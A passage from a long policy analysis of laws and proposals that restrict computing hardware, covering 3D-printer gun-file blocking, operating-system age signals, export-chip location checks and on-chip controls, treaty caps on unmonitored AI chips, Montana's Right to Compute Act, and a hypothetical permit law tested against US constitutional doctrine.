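More than nine in ten of the blocked jobs would be lawful. These numbers are invented, and no state has set a permitted error rate yet, but the same problem arises whenever software searches for something very rare. A system that examined ordinary computers for unauthorised AI training would probably have it too.

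Software can certainly recognise an exact copy of a popular gun file, and probably a slightly altered one, so Stevenson goes too far in concluding that detection can never work. Supporters expect the extra difficulty to discourage most would-be gun makers, as Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. That seems plausible for a teenager who downloads a well-known design, but much less so for people who make guns to sell, who have a strong reason to learn the workarounds and, as EFF points out, can build a printer from widely available parts.

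Farrar also reports a fear that governments would extend the list of forbidden objects once every printer could check against it. They might add the whistles that protesters have printed for demonstrations against immigration raids, for example, and companies might want to block copies of their spare parts. New York has no current plans to go beyond guns, but adding an object would only require updating the list, which is much easier than putting the software into every printer.

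### Open-source firmware

Many printers run Marlin or Klipper, two free firmware programs that owners can adapt. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported that the California bill would make it a crime to disable or circumvent the blocking technology, and that EFF thought this would effectively outlaw third-party firmware. But by then the bill made this a crime only if the person intended to make guns or to help others make them illegally, so it would not have covered someone who installed Klipper just to print faster.

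The rule on what companies could sell was a bigger threat. A manufacturer can hardly guarantee that a printer will check every job if the owner can replace the checking program. Marlin and Klipper are also licensed under version 3 of the GPL, which entitles buyers of household products to install modified versions. A company that sold a home printer with a locked copy of either program would probably breach the licence, so it would have to use other firmware or put the check somewhere else.

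3D Printing Industry reported that Adafruit, a New York company that sells open-source electronics, was worried about open firmware and about printers that work offline, which could not fetch new lists of forbidden designs. A later California Senate analysis lists Software Freedom Conservancy, community workshops and small manufacturers among the opponents. Michael Weinberg, who petitioned to keep 3D printers open to other companies' materials, argues in 3D Printing Industry's *Legal and Regulatory* that legislators have overlooked how printers work, and that hobbyists were already using other automated machines before 3D-printed guns made the news. He does not object to gun control itself.

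The constitutional objections remain unsettled. The Senate Judiciary Committee saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, because the bill regulated machines rather than guns, but it was less sure about free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2026 that the First Amendment protects code for printing guns only if the code expresses something, which may help a state defend blocking software. But the committee acknowledged that putting a limiting device on machines with many other uses was "a new step".

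### What became of the state bills

| State | Measure | Outcome | Effect on printer sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | HB 2321, on blocking technology | Died in committee, March 2026 | None |
| Washington | HB 2320, on people who make guns | Signed, March 2026 | No blocking requirement |
| New York | Part of the 2026–27 budget | Signed, May 2026 | About 2029, if a working group finds blocking feasible |
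| California | AB 2047, on blocking technology | Signed, September 2026 | About 2030, if a standards body acts soon |

Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* proposed the strictest technical test, requiring 3D printers to include blocking software that "a user with significant technical skill" could not bypass. According to BillTrack50's *Requiring three-dimensional printers be equipped with certain blocking technologies* (2026), the rule would have applied from July 2027, which would have given manufacturers little more than a year to develop the software.

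The state's other bill became law on 24 March. NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called it a "3D-printing ban". Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* seems more accurate. It says the bill targets people's intent and does not notably affect normal printing.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's measure on 27 May, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), state agencies have 90 days to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend standards. Officials have nine more months to issue rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If the group finds blocking technologically infeasible,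 officials don't have to issue rules until it finds otherwise. The state may also build a library of gun files for companies to test their software on.

New York defines a 3D printer broadly enough to include CNC machines, which shape objects by cutting material away and often cost tens of thousands of dollars. EFF had called this absurd because factories are the main buyers, but the definition stayed in the law. EFF had also complained that the proposal required buyers to collect their machines in person and made no exception even for licensed gunsmiths. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the final rule on sales, does not mention in-person sales and exempts gunsmiths who hold both state and federal licences and get written approval from the attorney general. A university or a car-parts factory still has to buy a machine with blocking technology.

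California's bill changed much more. Until the summer, it set fixed dates, including December 2029 for the start of a ban on unapproved printers. It also provided for fines of up to $25,000 per violation and a state list of compliant models. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that dozens of people testified against the bill at a committee hearing, and that the committee approved it with amendments it did not present at the hearing. The Assembly passed the new version 60 to 18 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

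CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From July 2027, the Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards, has issued a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to set minimum requirements. The ban on selling printers that don't meet them begins a year later. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

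The amendments also removed the crime of circumvention, the specific fines and the compulsory list. They narrowed the forbidden items to complete firearms and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun. The final law is broader, though, in that it drops the June version's exemption for printers made only for aerospace, car and engineering companies, an exemption that EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) had dismissed as a way to limit corporate opposition. It exempts only machines used exclusively for film and stage props, unless the department adds more exceptions.

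Morales (2026) notes in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that owners can keep the printers they have. Selling one second-hand may be illegal, because the ban covers any sale in the state and no longer includes the June version's exception for older printers.

Stevenson calls the law "effectively neutered" because he expects ASTM never to publish a standard. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) praised it as groundbreaking, and the group had told legislators that the technology already exists. Stevenson seems too certain, since ASTM could meet the law's condition with a modest standard, such as one covering known files and close copies. Much will depend on which companies help write the standard. Firms that sell detection software would profit from one, and large printer makers could use it to shut out rivals that use open firmware.

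### Age signals in operating systems

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is meant to protect children online. Other state laws require apps to treat children differently, but developers often don't know whether a user is a child. The legislature's solution was to have the device collect age information once and share it with every app. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the aim as providing a secure, real-time indicator that developers can rely on to comply with those laws. The same amendments removed earlier provisions on parental controls.

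From January 2027, an operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account and place the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When an app requests the user's age, the system sends only the bracket. *Age verification signals* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this signal "non-identifying". The Act does not require an identity document, and a parent or child can enter a false age, though people often call it an age verification law. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each child affected by an intentional one.

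Apple and Google could adapt fairly easily, because they already run user accounts and had built tools for sharing an age range with apps. Google publicly supported the bill. The Act was harder for volunteer projects, which it also covered because it applied to anyone who develops, licenses or controls an operating system for a general-purpose computer. Debian's volunteers do not keep central user accounts or know who has installed their system, and many copies run on servers that no child will ever use. Debian could add a question about age, but its licences would let anyone remove the question and distribute the result. It also could not bar Californians from using the system and still call it free software.

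Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote the Act, introduced AB 1856 in February 2026 after Linux developers and EFF raised these concerns, CyberInsider reports. The bill no longer counts an organisation as an operating system provider if its licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the software, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. In May, EFF warned that the bill would also make browsers and websites ask for users' ages. Legislators removed that requirement, and EFF dropped its opposition to the bill.

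The Senate approved AB 1856 by 39 to 0 on 26 August, and the Assembly by 69 to 0 the next day. Newsom had until the end of September to veto it. If he did not, the exemption will apply when the Act takes effect.

The exemption depends on the software's licence, not on who wrote it, so it should protect companies such as Red Hat as well as volunteers. It may be less clear for systems that combine free software with firmware that recipients are not allowed to modify. Debian's installer now includes such firmware because many laptops need it for Wi-Fi. A strict reader could argue that such a system does not fully qualify, although that would defeat the amendment's obvious purpose.

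### Which objections moved officials

Practical objections were the most effective in all three disputes. The FCC narrowed its guidance after engineers showed that it reached well beyond radio settings, New York and California made their printer rules depend on feasibility, and Wicks exempted systems whose developers could not realistically comply. Objections to the rules' aims mostly failed. EFF still opposes AB 1043 as a threat to anonymity and privacy, but the Act will take effect in January. New York also enacted print blocking without any safeguard against software that reports what people print.

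Officials can accept practical objections more easily because they can meet them without giving up their goal. But these objections hold only until the practical problem is solved. New York's working group could declare blocking feasible in a few years, and the sales ban would then follow without another vote.

The exemption for free operating systems also did little to weaken the law because most children use phones and laptops from large companies, so an age signal is still useful if a few Linux computers do not send it. A similar exemption for printer firmware would defeat the purpose of the law, because anyone who wanted to print a gun could install the exempt firmware. An exemption from a restriction on AI computing would have the same effect if the exempt computers were powerful enough to do the forbidden work.

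## Controls on AI chips and right-to-compute laws

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few manufacturers. Most proposals for restricting AI development therefore concentrate on these chips and leave home computers alone, at least at first. Some state legislators have instead pursued right-to-compute laws, which limit government power to restrict the ownership or use of computing resources.

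The proposals usually measure computing power in units of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. A set of chips counts as 16 "H100-equivalents" if together they perform as many operations per second as 16 H100s. A home computer is far below that. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025, is roughly 0.4 times as fast as an H100, and most home computers have something much slower.

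### Location checks on exported chips

The narrowest proposal, the Chip Security Act, would only reveal where a chip is. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them through other countries. The act would require manufacturers to build in measures that detect such smuggling, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for it. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House bill in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

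The House Rules Committee (2025) published a version of the text that August. It would make the Commerce Department require that, before anyone exports a covered chip or transfers it within a foreign country, the chip have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. The rule would apply even to a single chip, but not to a card bought and used in the United States. As introduced, the bill covered chips in export-control categories that include a few of the fastest gaming cards, so a gamer abroad could end up with a card that has a location check.

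Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three forms the check could take: inspections of the site, statements by the company, or "pings". In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is:

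300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

A chip that responds quickly enough to a ping from a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing. The ping does not reveal the chip's street address or what it is computing.

The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies on AI safety, argues that without location checks, export officials must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes foreign customers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. It says the checks would let American companies export more, and that the pings they use protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The privacy claims are plausible for a check that shows only which region a data-centre chip is in. But a chip that signs replies to a distant server already has part of what remote attestation needs, and a later law could require it to report more.

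In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise in technical discussions. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The CAIS Action Fund adds that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, and that companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. Even a feasible check may be risky. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that it could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. How serious the risk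 is depends on the design, which the bill leaves open.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Legis1 reported a 42–0 vote. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate would probably add the measure to the annual defence bill, along with two others against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

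It had not become law by early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that hearings about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy had revived interest in chip legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The defence bill improves their prospects because President Trump wants the military spending in it.

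### Chips that report or limit their use

On-chip controls are mechanisms built into an AI chip that can report its location or use, or limit what it does. Several proposals cover reporting use and limiting what the chip does, as well as reporting location.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out one version of these controls in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Owners of large amounts of AI hardware would first report their computing to a national agency. Later, the chips would also report it directly to an international agency, whose member countries would agree on legally binding limits. The agency could lower those limits as better algorithms made each chip more productive. Aguirre suggests limiting a single running AI system to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which is far more computing power than a home computer has.

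Aguirre's Keep the Future Human compares AI computing with enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make, but argues that chips are easier to control because they can contain security hardware. It notes that most modern phones already install only approved system software and can be made useless to a thief. Phone makers mostly justify these features as protection for the owner, whereas Aguirre would use similar ones to enforce a limit on the owner.

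In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips and pause in the mid-2030s, once models matched human geniuses, to work on making them safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. He says the plan is meant to make the deal "trustless", meaning neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either government stop them at any time, and would have cruder kill switches until the software was ready.

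The registration rules have no minimum quantity, so they would cover the purchase of even one specialised AI chip. Alexander says ordinary people can judge by price whether a device contains such a chip. An H100 costs about $40,000 by his figure, so a cheaper device does not contain one. He compares the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without turning a country into a police state. He adds that the Trump administration imposed several similar conditions on chip makers in January 2026, including identity checks on customers, and that hardly anyone objected.

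Plan A also covers home computers. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might cap and tax it. They might also require makers to redesign laptop and phone chips so that the chips could not train AI. Alexander presents the redesign as the milder option because it would make taxes and limits unnecessary. As he says, nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but that is because the restriction would be built into the machine. For owners, the redesign is arguably the bigger change. They could pay a tax and still get a general-purpose computer, but no owner could train AI on a redesigned one.

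The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom. The plan would instead make companies publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough computing power could build comparable ones. He worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publishing rule, which would leave users with less freedom and the leading companies with more power.

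### Treaty caps on unmonitored chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thinks nobody knows how to make an AI much smarter than humans without losing control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such development, possibly for decades. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, outside a monitored facility.

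They chose 16 partly because of how long a training run would take. At the low numerical precision that suits AI work, and assuming that the chips achieve half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

An owner could therefore do small training runs without supervision, but a forbidden run would take impractically long. The choice of limit also depended on what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They admit that a limit of 16 chips would already be challenging to enforce, and that the coalition might later have to lower it to eight.

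The third consideration was hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody would exceed the limit by having a few old games consoles. They are right about ordinary homes, since it would take nearly 40 RTX 5090s to reach the limit. But the memory rule could affect some hobbyists. Apple has sold a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics. If the coalition counted all of it as accelerator memory, three of these Macs in one house would exceed the limit, although they are much slower than 16 H100s and cost far less. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could easily fix this.

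Above the limit, owners would keep their chips but accept inspectors, cameras and sensors. Small clusters might have to move into a larger data centre, where the owner could use them remotely. Later, on-chip controls could replace some inspections. The draft also allows for "remote deactivation capabilities" if the coalition's council could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms robust enough for this are probably two to five years away.

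Better algorithms could make the limit obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To hold abilities constant, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. In the fourth year it would drop below a single RTX 5090. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable". People who want to keep home computers free therefore have some reason to prefer the research ban to monitoring, though the ban restricts what people may study and publish.

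Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, suggest a lower figure. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes making it illegal to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They say the proposal brings them no joy, but argue that a limit set too high "means everyone dies", while one set too low hampers a few people with interesting projects. Exceeding the limit would take nine chips, which would cost at least $270,000. Their online treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead uses 16, which a note describes as twice the book's clearly safe limit but probably still safe for some time.

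| Proposal | Main function of the control | Where it starts | Would it cover a home computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Verifies location | One exported chip | Not in the US; possibly a top gaming card sold abroad |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Reports and limits computing | Large holdings, with a limit of about 100,000 H100s per AI system | No |
| Plan A | Lets either government halt AI chips | One specialised AI chip | Not now, but later chips might be unable to train AI |
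| MIRI's draft agreement | Keeps larger clusters in monitored facilities | More than 16 H100-equivalents | No, unless better algorithms force the limit down |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Bans larger unmonitored holdings | More than eight H100s | No, with the same proviso |

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that the current course is more dangerous, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten of them, might gain permanent power. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is distant will weigh a definite increase in government power against a speculative increase in corporate power.

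### Nvidia, China and the civil-liberties groups

China objected to on-chip controls before the United States had required any. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed to meet US export rules for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no evidence. American experts had proposed such features, but that does not show that Nvidia's chips have them. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's.

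Nvidia responded within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's graphics processors (GPUs) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Reber argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so one stolen key could do harm well outside AI laboratories.

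Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. It kept conversations private but gave officials access through keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and buyers did not trust it. Reber also rejects comparing a kill switch to features that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those features. He likens a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

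The security argument is sound for mechanisms that can disable many chips at once, since these need extraordinary protection, but it is much weaker against a location check that cannot turn anything off. Nvidia is also less committed to owners' control than Reber's language suggests. Its recent chips accept only firmware that the company has signed. In 2021 it sold gaming cards designed to detect cryptocurrency mining and run it at roughly half speed, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia told buyers about the limit, so it was not a secret backdoor, but it still restricted what owners could compute.

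Nvidia's motives are at least partly commercial. It was trying to keep selling in China, where customers have an obvious reason to avoid chips that the US government could switch off. Nvidia said in its statement that a kill switch would harm America's economic interests. The chip makers' association represents companies that would have to build the controls and might lose sales because of them. A commercial motive does not make the security argument wrong, but neither Nvidia nor the association is defending an individual's right to change a chip's firmware.

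The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Free Software Foundation and Software Freedom Conservancy defend owners' rights over their devices, but they do not seem to have taken a public position on the Chip Security Act, Plan A or the treaty drafts. Their records suggest they might object to some of these measures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against the Clipper chip, and Richard Stallman's objection to "treacherous computing" would cover any chip that keeps a key from its owner and lets someone else control it. Because these groups mostly represent individuals, a location check on a cloud company's exported chips would be a low priority for them, but Plan A's redesigned laptops would affect their supporters directly.

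### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was the first state to pass a law against government restrictions on computing. Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in January 2025, and it became law on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to compute from the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. Its preamble acknowledges concern in the technology industry that powerful computing may endanger the public, but warns of "far-reaching restrictions" on private ownership.

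The central rule, now section 2-10-204 of the Montana code, requires government limits on people's freedom to own computing resources or use them "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply to laws that limit basic rights.

The Act defines a "compelling government interest" as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify, but reducing officials' paperwork would not. The Act does not define "narrowly tailored", which in constitutional law means that a measure closely fits its purpose and does not restrict much more than it has to. "Demonstrably" presumably requires evidence as well as a good intention.

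Suppose Montana required a permit for anyone with more than 16 H100s, to prevent dangerous AI. The state would have to show that clusters of that size create a serious danger, that permits would reduce it, and that a milder measure, such as a duty to report large purchases, would not be enough. The state might succeed. A ban on all graphics cards would fail, because almost everyone who owns one uses it to play games or edit videos.

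The Act gives four examples of interests that count as compelling, and says that there may be others:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres, such as unreasonable noise.

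The Montana Legislature's earlier draft allowed regulation only for compelling interests in "public health or safety". The final text dropped that limit, which left the state more room to regulate.

They also weakened the rule on critical infrastructure. The bill's original title referred to "shutdown capabilities" for facilities that an AI system controls. The enacted version requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the system, and the policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A plan written under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline or penalty, and it covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it does not define.

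The words "for lawful purposes" may leave a loophole in the right. If Montana made unlicensed AI training a crime, the state could argue that such training was no longer a lawful purpose, so the Act did not protect it. A court would probably resist that reading because it would let the legislature avoid the test by banning an activity outright, but the text does not rule that reading out.

The Act binds only Montana's state and local governments, not companies, so Apple can still refuse unapproved apps there and Nvidia can still reject altered firmware. It leaves federal law untouched and preserves intellectual property law, so breaking a digital lock in Montana is as risky as it was before. But the Act defines "computational resources" broadly, covering hardware, software, sensors and anything else that helps to process information. A Montana version of California's rule on 3D printers would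 very likely have to pass the Act's test.

### Other states and the limits on data centres

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, promotes a model Right to Compute Act for other states to copy. Legislators in Ohio introduced a bill of the same name in 2025. In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. A later legislature could not repeal that right by an ordinary vote, as it could Montana's right-to-compute law.

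Data centres drew livelier debate in many state capitols in 2026. Residents complained about electricity prices, water use and noise, and legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed pausing construction. These bills can conflict with right-to-compute bills, because a definition of computational resources as broad as Montana's includes data centres.

If Montana paused construction, a developer could sue under the Right to Compute Act. The state could use the nuisance example to defend blocking a site whose cooling fans kept the neighbours awake, but that would hardly justify a statewide pause, and higher electricity bills are not normally a legal nuisance. The state would have to argue that affordable power is itself a compelling interest, or that a company barred from building in one place can still own and use its computers elsewhere. The second argument seems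 better suited to an ordinary zoning decision than to a statewide ban.

A right-to-compute law could therefore help data-centre companies more than people with a computer at home, whom hardly any state has tried to restrict. A long pause in data-centre construction could hold back AI development without locking anyone's machine, even though its sponsors are mostly worried about electricity bills.

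## Would these measures stop a government restriction on AI computing?

No legislature seems to have required home computers to refuse unlicensed AI work, so the clearest way to test the measures is to invent a law that does. The AI Computing Permit Act, or Permit Act for short, is imaginary. It has three rules:

- New PCs and graphics cards may run only firmware that carries a government-approved signature.
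- Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²² operations without a government permit.
- Anyone who alters, replaces or disables the firmware commits a crime.

A signature does not reveal what a machine is computing, so the government would presumably approve only firmware that recognises large training runs and stops those without a permit. The limit of 10²² operations is the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval. An RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ AI operations a second if it achieves half its maximum speed. To reach the limit, one card would need:

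10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months.

A hobbyist with ten such cards could reach that level in a month. The Permit Act would therefore restrict some home users, which makes it harsher on them than most real proposals, which would not lock today's home computers.

### The Permit Act under US federal law

Congress could probably pass a law requiring every new PC to be locked. The Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, which includes the sale of PCs, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court allowed it to ban even cannabis that people grew at home for their own use. A president or an agency acting alone would have more trouble. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required agencies to show clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and no existing statute seems to give that permission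 for a lock requirement.

A copyright exemption would not protect an owner charged under a separate criminal statute with replacing the firmware on her graphics card, even if the Librarian of Congress had granted one for graphics cards. An exemption lifts only section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. The statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces, bars anyone from using an exemption as a defence even against other parts of copyright law. The Librarian has no power over a separate criminal statute.

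In the 2024 rule (published on GovInfo), the exemptions for vehicles and security research state that they are no defense to "liability under other applicable laws". The exemption for vehicle repair also covers only "lawful modification". If a future exemption for PCs used the same phrase, it would not cover a change that the Permit Act prohibited, and the owner might be liable under both the Permit Act and the DMCA.

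State laws would not stop a federal restriction on AI computing. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law if Congress says so, if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal rules requiring new PCs to reject graphics cards without approved firmware would override Oregon's limits on parts pairing. The rest of Oregon's repair law would survive, because a company can supply screens and manuals while obeying the federal rules. The Montana Legislature's *Preemption by federal law* (2025) states that nothing in that state's Right to Compute Act "may be construed to preempt federal laws".

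A state could still refuse to help enforce the federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks on gun buyers. States have used the same freedom over cannabis, which remains illegal under federal law. State and local police make most drug arrests, so shops sell cannabis openly where state law allows it. If Montana's police ignored the Permit Act, federal agents would struggle to find people who had changed the firmware on a computer at home. Montana's refusal would weaken the rule on new hardware much less, because federal officials could enforce it against a few manufacturers without the state's help.

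### What the "code is speech" cases protect

The owner's best remaining argument is that the Permit Act violates the First Amendment. Courts first ask whether an activity counts as speech, and then whether the law targets its content. The court in *Green v. Department of Justice*, a challenge to section 1201, explained that a law aimed at content faces strict scrutiny and a neutral one faces intermediate scrutiny, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny. Many laws survive intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

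The slogan "code is speech" comes mostly from three appeals court rulings of 1999 to 2001. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit read all three more narrowly than many programmers do.

| Case | Code in dispute | Ruling on speech | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Source code for an encryption program | Cryptographers' source code is expressive | Export licensing was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion |
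| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code for a professor's website | The First Amendment protects source code | Intermediate scrutiny; the case returned to the lower court |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | DeCSS, which decrypts DVDs | Code is speech when it informs another programmer | Intermediate scrutiny; the ban on posting DeCSS survived |
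| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | Purely functional code is not covered | The publisher lost without reaching any level of scrutiny |

*Bernstein* is the case most favourable to programmers. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a government licence before he could post his encryption program online. Judge Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations, in a passage quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She held that a licensing system for expression may delay it only for a short, fixed period and must allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to prove that suppression is needed. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. Other judges can therefore borrow the reasoning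 but do not have to follow it.

In *Junger v. Daley*, the judges treated source code as protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They then addressed its practical effects by allowing regulation that serves a substantial government interest. In *Corley*, the court distinguished speech from function more sharply, saying that code a programmer addresses to a computer is never speech, even though it communicates instructions. DeCSS could also inform human readers, but the ban applied because of its ability to unlock DVDs, which the court did not regard as speech.

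The 2026 case arose from a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed people files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The Third Circuit held that courts must consider the kind of code, who uses it to communicate with whom, for what purpose, and what it expresses, if anything. The court said that a capacity to teach is not enough, since robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, an example it borrowed from the law professor Orin Kerr. Defense Distributed, which publishes the gun files, had listed its file formats without explaining which ones the law covered or what ideas they conveyed, and it declined a chance to add those details.

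According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection because the court confirmed that some code is covered. But the law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the ruling "a new test and a new obstacle". The obstacle seems more important for individuals, who must now prove that their use of code is expressive before the government has to justify anything.

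Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates must also show some further sign of expressiveness. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

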